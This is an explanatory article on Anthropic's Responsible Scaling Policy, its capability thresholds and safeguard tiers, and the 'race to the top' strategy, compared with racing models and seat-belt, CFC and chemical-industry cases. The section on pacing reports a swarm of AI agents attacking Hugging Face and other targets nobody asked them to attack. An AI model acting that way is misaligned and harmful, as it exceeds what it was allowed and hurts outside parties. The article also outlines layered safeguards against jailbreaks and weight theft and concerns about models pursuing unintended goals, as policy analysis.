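# Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the "Race to the Top" in AI Safety

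## Anthropic, its scaling policy and the two kinds of race

Anthropic is an American artificial-intelligence company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. These programs learn from very large bodies of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Anthropic is one of the frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. One founder, Dario Amodei, is the chief executive. Another, Sam McCandlish, leads much of the company's safety work, according to a post of his in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

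The company sells access to Claude. The public can use it at Claude.ai, and businesses can build it into their own software through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. Large employers also buy it for their staff. Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement that gives the more than 276,000 employees of KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, access to Claude. Legally, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and by late 2026 its shares traded on the stock market, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

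In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he began as a biologist and moved to AI in 2014 because he expected it to become the most effective way to speed up medical research. He soon concluded that AI would also bring serious risks. By 2016 he was working on them, while still asking himself whether he should be in the field at all. He decided that the danger depended heavily on how people built and governed the systems, rather than being fixed. A company that built them carefully might therefore lower the risk from its own models and, by example, from everyone else's. Amodei presents this idea as what led to Anthropic.

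### How an if-then commitment works

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. In AI, "scaling" means making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, no company had published a safety framework of this kind before. The design drew on a proposal from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic writes and amends the policy, and its board must approve each change.

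When Anthropic wrote the policy, the worst dangers did not yet exist, but the company thought they might appear quickly. It therefore built the policy out of if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. A company that makes such a promise must be able to tell when a model has become dangerous and have the safeguards ready, but it does not have to predict when that will happen.

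Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), for example, sets out the procedure step by step for the biological-weapons threshold, which it labels CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic drew the line there because such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do that kind of damage, and the company saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much.

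Testing begins with a screen that checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through full testing. A model qualifies if automated tests in the risky subjects show a gain equivalent to at least four times the Effective Compute, a measure that combines raw computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. It also qualifies if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated since the last full testing. A model that meets neither condition needs no further tests, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, may order them anyway.

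In the full assessment, Anthropic's staff map the most likely routes to harm: who might try to build a weapon, what steps they would take, and where they now lack skills that a model could supply. The staff then have to argue that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold, even with the ordinary improvements that outsiders could make after training. If they can't, Anthropic acts as though the model had crossed the threshold, so doubt is enough to trigger the safeguards. There has been plenty of doubt in biology. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either.

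The "then" half of the commitment is a tier of safeguards, which Anthropic calls an AI Safety Level (ASL). In the first version of the policy, the term also applied to models, but since October 2024 it has meant only the safeguards. ASL-2 was the baseline for every Claude model in early 2025. It included training the model to avoid harmful answers, enforcing the usage rules, and security that could stop most opportunistic attackers. A model that reaches the CBRN-3 threshold requires ASL-3, which Anthropic first activated in May 2025. The company deliberately left ASL-4 and the tiers above it largely undefined, and hoped to define them once it better understood what more capable models would be like.

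ASL-3 has a Deployment Standard, against misuse, and a Security Standard, against theft. Misuse means that somebody coaxes dangerous help out of Claude through the ordinary product. In the plans that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, and which date from October 2024, there are four layers of defence against this:

- Access controls fit the safeguards to the user, so that a vetted safety tester, for instance, can work with different filters from the public's.
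- Classifiers, which are separate AI models, read each request and each answer while Claude is still producing it, and can step in at once.
- Slower classifiers go over the answers afterwards in more detail.
- Staff look for new "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model past its safeguards, and patch them quickly.

These safeguards don't help if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because the thief can run the model on other machines without Anthropic's filters. The Security Standard addresses this risk. Under the 2024 plans, employees would need authorisation from other people to access the weights, and their access would be temporary. Anthropic also planned to plant decoys, including fake weights, to detect intruders. ASL-3 security is meant to protect against thieves who do not work for a state. Anthropic reserved protection against state-level attackers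 for ASL-4.

Before releasing a model, Anthropic has to check that its deployment measures withstand persistent attempts at misuse and that the weights are secure against the kinds of thieves the safeguards are meant to stop. At the same time, it tests the model again to confirm that ASL-4 safeguards are unnecessary. If both checks succeed, it may deploy the model. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and they were not ready, version 2.1 required the company to promptly reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

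A model reached the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Such a model needed the Security Standard but not the Deployment Standard. Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the risks from a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend and explained how the company had reduced those risks to an acceptable level.

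### The versions of the policy

Anthropic has amended the policy eight times, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The table leaves out four of these amendments (versions 2.1, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3).

| Version | Effective date | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First edition: capability levels, matching ASLs, and a commitment to pause if the safeguards were not ready |
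| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Separate capability thresholds and required safeguards; a new threshold for AI research and development; less prescriptive testing rules |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | No requirement for ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite: company plans separate from industry recommendations; Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New wording of the automated-R&D threshold; changes to the scope, redaction and review of Risk Reports |

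Version 3.0 changed the "then" half of the commitments. Anthropic had previously framed all of them as promises about its own conduct, although Williams and Freund point out that a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards. For each threshold, the policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry list unilaterally, and it no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall short.

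The change is smaller for biological weapons than this may suggest. The wording of the old threshold is almost unchanged, though it now covers only chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic still promises to keep both kinds of ASL-3 safeguard, or better ones. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that neither their products nor stolen weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

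The two lists begin to differ at a further threshold, for novel weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace one of the world's few leading specialists and so allow a well-funded team to develop a new agent from start to finish. For such models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses. The industry recommendation is stricter, and probably means security at about SL4 on a scale from the research institute RAND, a level meant to protect the weights from state-level attackers.

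The Roadmaps and Risk Reports are the new parts of the policy. A Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals. Anthropic does not treat these goals as hard commitments, but it grades its own progress against them. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report, in which it describes what its models can do, what protections are in place and how much risk remains, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

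In a newsletter of 12 November 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still linked to version 3.4 as the current policy. The main amendment in version 3.4 concerns the threshold for automated R&D, meaning AI that takes over or dramatically speeds up AI research. A developer reaches this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling here means two years' worth of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of the methods, the effective increase is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer progressing at twice the normal rate would see roughly an 81-fold increase in a single year.

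Zinner reports that Anthropic said in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days earlier, had called it plausible that the models of mid-July already met the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Under the policy, a model past this threshold counts as "highly capable". If the public Risk Report on such a model omits information needed to judge the risk, Anthropic must give a fuller version to at least one outside reviewer, who then publishes comments. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch,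 reports that the company was also considering a further update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

### Race to the bottom, race to the top

A race to the bottom is a competition in which firms gain by cutting safety practices that slow them down. Suppose two developers have comparable models almost ready. One spends two months building filters to block questions about weapons, while the other releases at once and signs up the customers. Next time, the careful firm has a reason to spend one month, or none, even if everyone there would prefer to be careful.

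A race to the top is competition in which firms gain by matching or exceeding each other's safety practices. In the same example, customers or job applicants might favour the firm with the filters, which would give its rival a reason to build some too. Amodei uses the phrase to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to get the rest of the industry to adopt them. He warns that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. Other companies could also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its public analyses of risk could help society oversee the technology.

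The RSP was part of this plan. Anthropic hoped that announcing it would encourage other AI companies to introduce similar policies, and that these would in time become voluntary industry standards or inform new laws. Amodei acknowledges a tension in the overall strategy, because a company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards if it leads the field, but being ahead also accelerates the field.

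The policy can encourage a race to the top because it publicly commits to specific precautions, which rivals can copy and lawmakers can turn into legal duties. But it also sets the terms on which a company can keep building stronger models. A firm that can call its scaling responsible may find it easier to keep competing and so push its rivals to hurry, which can feed a race to the bottom.

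## How Anthropic has stated the strategy since 2021

In its launch announcement on 28 May 2021, Anthropic (2021) reported that it had raised $124 million to make large AI systems more reliable, easier to interpret and easier to steer. Amodei said the company expected to focus on research in the immediate term. The announcement does not mention rivals, industry standards or regulation.

Influence over other companies may still have been part of the plan. In a 2025 profile of Amodei, Big Technology described the early mission as building leading language models, adopting safe practices that would pressure others to follow, and publishing what the company learned, except for the core technical details of its models. But this is a journalist's summary written four years later, and the early company document that co-founder Jack Clark showed the reporter was only a list of possible company names.

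### The case for working at the frontier

On 8 March 2023, Anthropic gave a fuller account of the strategy in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Its central argument is that making AI safe requires working on the most capable models. Some dangers might arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how every method changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, experiments on them are probably the only way to get convincing evidence of the danger. Anthropic added that using another company's model through an API would not be enough, because much of the research requires developing the model in-house. Jared Kaplan, another founder, made the same case to Vox that July, when he called safety research "very, very bottlenecked" by the difficulty of running experiments on frontier models.

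This argument explains why a safety-minded company would want its own frontier models, but it doesn't require any rival to behave differently. The essay mentions other developers at only a few points. If the safety problem proved hard but solvable, Anthropic expected its main contribution to be finding and spreading safe ways to train powerful systems. If the problem proved unsolvable, Anthropic would collect the evidence and raise the alarm so that others could help stop the development of dangerous systems. Anthropic also suggested that AI developers might invest more in safety if research showed that safer models were more valuable to their users. This idea comes closest to what Anthropic later called a race to the top.

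Andy Matuschak wrote in notes on the essay that he found it unpersuasive for this reason. He asked why other labs would take any notice of safety work that Anthropic published. He also objected that Anthropic had left out incentives, since its founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up. The essay offers little response to either objection.

Anthropic acknowledged that safety research at the frontier could hasten the release of dangerous technology, and at the time it responded by holding back. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it widely, and it began to deploy Claude only when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. It also generally did not publish its work on making models more capable. By 2026 Amodei was arguing that a company has more influence on others when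 it leads, which is hard to reconcile with staying behind the best public models. In the essay, Anthropic also anticipated the RSP, saying it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards.

### The phrase and the policy in 2023

The earliest traceable first-hand use of "race to the top" is in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), a statement for a US Senate subcommittee dated 25 July 2023. The phrase does not appear in the launch announcement or the March essay. Anthropic had just launched a model called Claude 2, and Amodei described the model's safety measures as a contribution to a "race to the top" on safety and hoped that they would inspire others to raise the bar further. Anthropic did not publish the RSP until two months later, so the example for rivals to follow was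 a product.

Amodei told the senators that some developers would behave irresponsibly whatever Anthropic did, and he recommended that every new model be required to pass safety tests before release. He accepted that such rules might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary. Ideally, though, companies would compete to be the first able to deploy the next generation of systems safely. In this version of the strategy, the law would push companies to make their models safe, and they would compete to meet its standard first.

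When it announced the RSP on 19 September, Anthropic (2023) described a similar mechanism that relied on a voluntary policy instead of the law. The policy required the company to pause the training of stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. A company under that rule must solve the safety problem before it can grow further, so it has a commercial incentive to do the safety work. Anthropic hoped this would create a race to the top "if adopted as a standard across frontier labs".

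The race that Anthropic described in September 2023 could start only after rivals had accepted similar limits. Suppose two developers have both adopted such limits, and each has a model capable of helping someone build a weapon. Whichever finishes its safeguards first can release first, so both have a commercial reason to hire security engineers. If only one has adopted the limits, it has to wait while the other sells its model. The announcement gave rivals no particular reason to accept limits. Anthropic merely hoped the document would provide "useful inspiration" to other companies, policymakers and nonprofits.

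In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, Anthropic wrote that its wish to see every frontier developer adopt a policy like the RSP had motivated it to publish its own. But the September announcement credits METR, then called ARC Evals, with originating the broader framework behind the RSP. Other companies could have adopted that framework without Anthropic, which makes it harder to claim that they were following its lead.

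In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), delivered at the British government's summit on 1 November 2023, Amodei included governments in the race to the top. He called policies like the RSP a prototype for regulation rather than a substitute for it. He did not want lawmakers to copy Anthropic's text, which he considered a first attempt and almost certainly flawed. He hoped that companies and countries would "build off each others' ideas", with companies improving on one another's versions and governments turning the best parts into systems of testing and auditing.

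He also described the policy's effect inside Anthropic. He had spent 10–20% of his own time on it for three months, and another founder had spent half of theirs, which showed staff that the leadership was serious. The policy's deadlines became part of product planning, because missing one could stop the company from training models or shipping products on time. Several teams, including security and interpretability, had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of preparing the ASL-3 safeguards before the company had models that needed them.

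### Reputation as the driving force

A year later, Anthropic expressed its desire to be copied in the opening lines of the policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in the version that took effect that October, states that the governance of AI risk should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

Amodei explained the phrase at more length in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He called the race to the top Anthropic's "theory of change", its account of how its actions would produce the result it wanted. By behaving well, Anthropic would put pressure on its competitors to do the same. He said the aim was to make it possible for every company to be "the good guy", not just Anthropic.

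Amodei's main example was mechanistic interpretability, research into what happens inside AI models. One of Anthropic's early teams worked on it under Chris Olah, a founder of both the company and the field. The team published its results for three or four years, although the work had no commercial use. According to Amodei, other companies then started to do the same research, some because Anthropic's work inspired them and others because they worried about looking less responsible than their competitors. He said Anthropic's recruits had added to the pressure. Once rivals had interpretability teams too, Anthropic lost its advantage and had to find something new to be first at. Amodei welcomed this because each round would "bid up" the importance of behaving well.

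This account supplies the motive that the 2023 announcement lacked. A rival does not need to have accepted any rule in advance, as long as it cares about its reputation. But concern for reputation constrains a company less than a rule that blocks a release. Interpretability is easy to copy because a company that wants to look responsible can pay for a team of interpretability researchers and publish papers without delaying any product.

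In 2025 Amodei used the same idea to defend himself after Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei told Big Technology that this was an "outrageous lie" and that he had always wanted others to emulate Anthropic's safety practices. Fortune (2025) reported that he pointed out that Anthropic had been the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy and had meant it as an example. A spokesperson for Nvidia responded by accusing Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would hurt open-source developers, and said that this was no "race to the top".

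By January 2026, when he published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei was more guarded about regulation than he had been in his Senate testimony. He still considered government action necessary, but warned that it could destroy economic value or coerce people who doubted the risks and might turn out to be right. He wanted rules to be as simple and light as possible, though he thought there was a decent chance that much stronger measures would eventually be needed.

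### The four mechanisms of February 2026

When Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, it listed four ways it had hoped the original RSP would work. Anthropic wrote the list in hindsight, but much of it matches what Amodei and the company said in 2023.

One was an "internal forcing function", a constraint that compels an organisation to act. If Anthropic could not launch or train a model without certain safeguards, its staff would treat the safeguards as part of the job and finish them sooner. Amodei had described this effect at the British summit. It could work even if no other company had heard of the RSP.

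The race to the top was the mechanism by which Anthropic had hoped to prompt rivals to write similar policies. In the September 2023 version, competition would begin to help once companies had adopted the policy. In the later version, adoption was the first stage of the race, which the announcement was supposed to start.

Anthropic also expected the capability thresholds to create more consensus about risk. If one of its models became able to guide someone through the whole production of a biological weapon, Anthropic would put its own safeguards in place, then show its evidence to other companies and governments and urge them to act too. For this to work, the tests for these thresholds had to be clear enough to convince people outside the company, including competitors with a commercial reason to doubt them.

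The remaining mechanism was to prepare for government action. Anthropic knew that some later safeguards, such as preventing misuse by attackers with the resources of a state, would probably be too difficult for a single company. It hoped that by the time models became that capable, the world would recognise the danger and governments would help put the safeguards in place. In February, Anthropic judged that the policy had done better at changing how Anthropic and other companies behaved than at creating consensus or getting governments to act.

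### Pacing and the definition of November 2026

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described Anthropic's course as a "middle way" between not building AI and building it recklessly. The company had set out to show that a developer could be careful and also succeed commercially, and to get AI companies to compete on safety. Commercial success is part of the demonstration because a careful company that failed would give its rivals reason to think they could not be careful and stay in business.

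Amodei no longer thought that this was enough. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He therefore proposed that developers slow the growth of their models' capabilities. As a first step, Anthropic would give embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, an ongoing view of its safety practices. It also called on governments to require the same of its competitors, following its familiar pattern of going first and asking others to match it. The other two steps were coordination among companies in democratic countries and then between governments worldwide, which no company can bring about by example alone.

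His November essay gives the fullest account of how the strategy is supposed to work. Anthropic builds the technology carefully and influences others in three ways. It publishes technical safety methods that other companies can adopt. Its responsible practices attract the best staff and encourage other companies to adopt similar ones. It also shares detailed risk analyses with the public, which improves society's oversight of AI. Amodei argues that this makes the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist.

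That last claim sets a demanding standard. Rivals that adopted safer practices after Anthropic did might have done so anyway, and any danger that Anthropic adds, for instance by giving them a reason to hurry, has to be subtracted from the benefit.

Amodei defines the race to the top in terms of example and "market-like forces", and explicitly excludes "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". A company that aims to set an example can release later and still succeed, provided that others copy the delay or the safeguards that caused it. If its aim were to finish first, every month spent on safeguards would help careless competitors.

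Amodei also believes that leading the field strengthens the effect, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Neither belief is part of his definition, but both give Anthropic reasons to hurry and stay near the front.

He compares these forces to Adam Smith's "invisible hand", the idea that people pursuing their own interests in a market can produce a wider benefit that none of them planned. He thinks they are strong but that people underestimate them because they are often implicit and come from many separate decisions. This also makes the claim difficult to check, since a company that starts a safety team after losing a candidate to Anthropic has little reason to announce why.

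The November essay proposes much more ambitious legislation than the January essay. Amodei bases it on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic has taken some first steps towards following them voluntarily, much as it once offered the RSP as a prototype for regulation.

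### The links in the argument

The routes can partly make up for one another. A law, for example, could bind a company that no job applicant or customer had managed to influence. In its full form, however, the strategy depends on the following links:

1. Anthropic's policy changes its own conduct, so that it builds safeguards or holds back models when it otherwise would not have done so.
2. Other developers adopt similar safety frameworks, and do so at least partly because of Anthropic.
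3. Those developers also put comparable safeguards into practice, including ones that cost them money or time.
4. Recruits, customers and investors reward caution enough to offset what a company gains by releasing sooner.
5. Anthropic's policies and published risk analyses help lawmakers to create duties that also bind unwilling companies.
6. Anthropic stays influential enough for others to follow it, without giving up the caution that it wants them to copy.
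7. The risk that Anthropic removes in these ways is greater than the risk it adds by competing at the frontier and speeding up the field.

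## When one firm's safety practice becomes the norm

Anthropic's strategy depends on rivals copying practices that cost them something. A simple two-firm game, made up for this reference, shows when they would. Each firm decides whether to adopt a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons. Three quantities matter:

- *c* is the cost of building and running the safeguard.
- *r* is what a firm gains from its rival if it alone has the safeguard: recruits, customers and the goodwill of officials.
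- *b* is what it loses to its rival in the same situation: users who dislike the restriction, such as biologists who would rather buy a more permissive model.

If both firms have the safeguard, or neither does, nobody has a reason to switch between them, so *r* and *b* drop out.

If the rival has no safeguard, adopting one earns the firm r − b − c and doing nothing earns 0, so the firm adopts if r > b + c. If the rival already has the safeguard, adopting it costs the firm c, while holding out gains it b but loses it r. The firm then adopts if −c > b − r, which is again r > b + c. Its best choice is therefore the same whatever its rival does.

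If c = 1 and b = 1, r has to be greater than 2. The table gives the payoffs for one reward above 2 and one below.

| Outcome | r = 3 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm adopts | 0 each | 0 each |
| One firm adopts: payoff to that firm | 1 | −0.5 |
| One firm adopts: payoff to its rival | −2 | −0.5 |
| Both firms adopt | −1 each | −1 each |

With r = 3, both firms adopt the practice. Each firm's payoff is 1 lower than if neither had adopted it, because the leader loses its advantage once its rival copies the practice. Amodei said this happened to Anthropic's advantage in interpretability research. The public gets two safeguards, a benefit that the payoffs don't include.

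With r = 1.5, neither firm adopts. The careful firm would still win more business than it lost, since 1.5 is more than 1, but the net gain would not cover the cost of the safeguard. Customers' preference for the safer company may therefore not be enough to start a race to the top.

A law that binds both firms gives each a payoff of −1, whatever the value of r. At r = 3 the law changes nothing, because both firms would adopt safeguards anyway. At r = 1.5 neither firm would adopt a safeguard without the law, but both do with it, because neither can win customers by going without one. Both firms would have reason to oppose the law unless they expected it to bring a benefit worth more than 1, such as fewer accidents that discredit the whole industry. A law that bound only one firm would give the other no reason to follow.

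The leader can also lower the cost of copying by publishing its method. If the cost falls from 1 to 0.25, r only has to exceed 1.25, so a rival facing r = 1.5 will now copy the safeguard.

### A race with no reward for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race in which caution only slows a team down. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which is assumed to be very powerful. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a fixed maximum, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

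A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The paper then looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than a rival's win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives a safety level of s = μ/(en). With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, each team chooses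 a safety level of 2/5, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If μ is at least en, the teams take full precautions.

The paper gives formulas for two other cases, in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. With μ = 2, the three formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
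| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams increases the risk because a team that fears a rival's success will take more chances to prevent it. Adding teams usually increases the risk too, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the greatest risks, and if skill matters enough, a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

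Knowing each other's capabilities is dangerous because teams can then tell when they need to gamble. When every team has this knowledge, the strongest always wins, but its safety level depends on its lead over the second-place team. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% risk of disaster. A lead of 1 or more allows full precautions.

This result is in tension with a policy under which Anthropic publishes what its models can do. The paper does note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust, and trust lowers enmity. Its model also leaves out uncertainty about how safe other teams are, so it cannot show whether publishing evidence about safeguards would help.

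The paper lists other simplifications, including equal enmity between all teams and a focus on the equilibrium rather than on how the race unfolds. The model also has a single prize, whereas AI companies release one model after another and can learn from accidents. Readers discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong, in *AI arms race*, suggested adding a government regulator and pointed out that teams may need some safety for their systems to work at all. Most importantly, the model has no customers or recruits who reward caution, so it has nothing like r. It can show how a race to the bottom works, but its assumptions rule out a race to the top. Finding out whether rewards for caution are large enough requires evidence from real industries.

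### Volvo's seat belt

In 1959 Volvo began fitting a three-point seat belt, which holds both the hips and the chest, as standard in two models sold in the Nordic countries. Rivals could copy the belt cheaply, and Volvo says it immediately made the patent available to all car makers. The patent had been in some doubt because another type of three-point belt already existed, according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*.

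The reward for fitting it was less certain. Volvo acknowledges that customers resisted the belt at first because they had found earlier belts awkward and not very protective. Belts spread quickly in Sweden, where more than three-quarters of new cars had them by 1961, according to the German patent office (DPMA) in *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*. But that figure covers belts in general and includes Volvo's own cars.

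In the United States, lawmakers played a large part. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a history and evaluation for the federal road-safety regulator, reports that Ford and Chrysler offered lap belts as an option on some 1956 models, before Volvo had its three-point belt. Wisconsin required lap belts in the front seats of new cars in 1961, and about half of the states had belt laws by 1964. American manufacturers had made front lap belts standard by 1964 or 1965. Federal rules did not require three-point belts in front seats until September 1973, 14 years after Volvo's first, and even then exempted cars with automatic protection such as airbags. Kahane classes cars up to the 1973 model year as predating three-point belts.

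Head restraints show the effect of a rule more clearly. Only 3% of 1967 cars and 12% of 1968 cars had them, but the share rose to 88% in the 1969 model year, when a federal standard took effect. Manufacturers moved sooner on steering columns that collapse in a crash. General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors fitted them to all their North American cars for 1967, ahead of the federal deadline of January 1968. Around the same time, however, the government was preparing that rule and a standard for the cars it bought.

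A company can have a safety framework without changing what it does, just as a car can have seat belts that people don't wear. Germany required belts in new cars from 1974 and made wearing them compulsory in 1976, but only about 60% of people wore them. After the government introduced a fine of 40 marks in August 1984, the share rose to over 90%.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that were once common in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. After two chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. In the meantime, it lobbied against regulation (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997).

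In 1975 Johnson Wax, a household-products maker that bought CFCs for its aerosols, announced that it would stop using them. Other large consumer-goods companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Public concern made this a race to the top, at least for aerosols. The companies moved faster than the federal government, which then proposed to phase out non-essential uses.

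But governments in Europe rejected the American approach, and producers there kept selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20% of the global market because of the US ban.

Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but they were too toxic or too expensive. It stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when the scientific case against CFCs seemed weaker and the threat of new rules had receded. In 1985, British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. The next year, DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer, and one of its managers thought strict US regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986, the company announced its support for international limits.

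Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's commercial interests helped bring about this change. CFCs were no longer very profitable. The company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and it expected to be better than its competitors at making them. Customers would not pay those prices while they could buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required a 50% cut in CFC production by 2000. According to Smith (1998), DuPont lobbied between 1986 and 1988 for a quick agreement and then for a stronger one. Yet the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* quotes a letter to the US Senate in which DuPont's chief, Richard Heckert, denied that the science pointed to a need for dramatic cuts. In March 1988 DuPont said it would phase out CFCs. A lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group,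 called this "a late conversion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

Rivals had their own reasons to follow. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that the world market was worth $2.7 billion a year and that companies in Japan and elsewhere were racing to develop substitutes. Falkner (2005) adds that industries that used CFCs became more important once the treaty was in force and they had to convert their products and processes. By 2010 the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances had reached 98%. DuPont's decision mattered because it supported a rule that could bind its competitors. If it had only stopped selling CFCs in 1986, customers could have bought them elsewhere.

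### Responsible Care and the nuclear operators

In the two previous cases, individual companies moved first, but in 1989 the main trade association of the American chemical industry tried to raise every company's standards at once with a programme called Responsible Care. The public had lost confidence in the industry, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Nash's research suggests that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government distrust or consider unsafe.

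Members had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Companies had to reduce their waste, for example, but the codes didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed itself once a year and reported to the association. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". As of King and Lenox's study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

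King and Lenox used a federal register of toxic emissions to test whether members had become cleaner. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The number of participating firms rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and these firms owned about a third of the facilities. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry, then tracked how the difference changed from year to year.

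Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The firm-level difference was 0.045 points a year on the researchers' scale, about a tenth of the typical variation in annual improvement. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not sped up its members' progress than that it had slowed them down.

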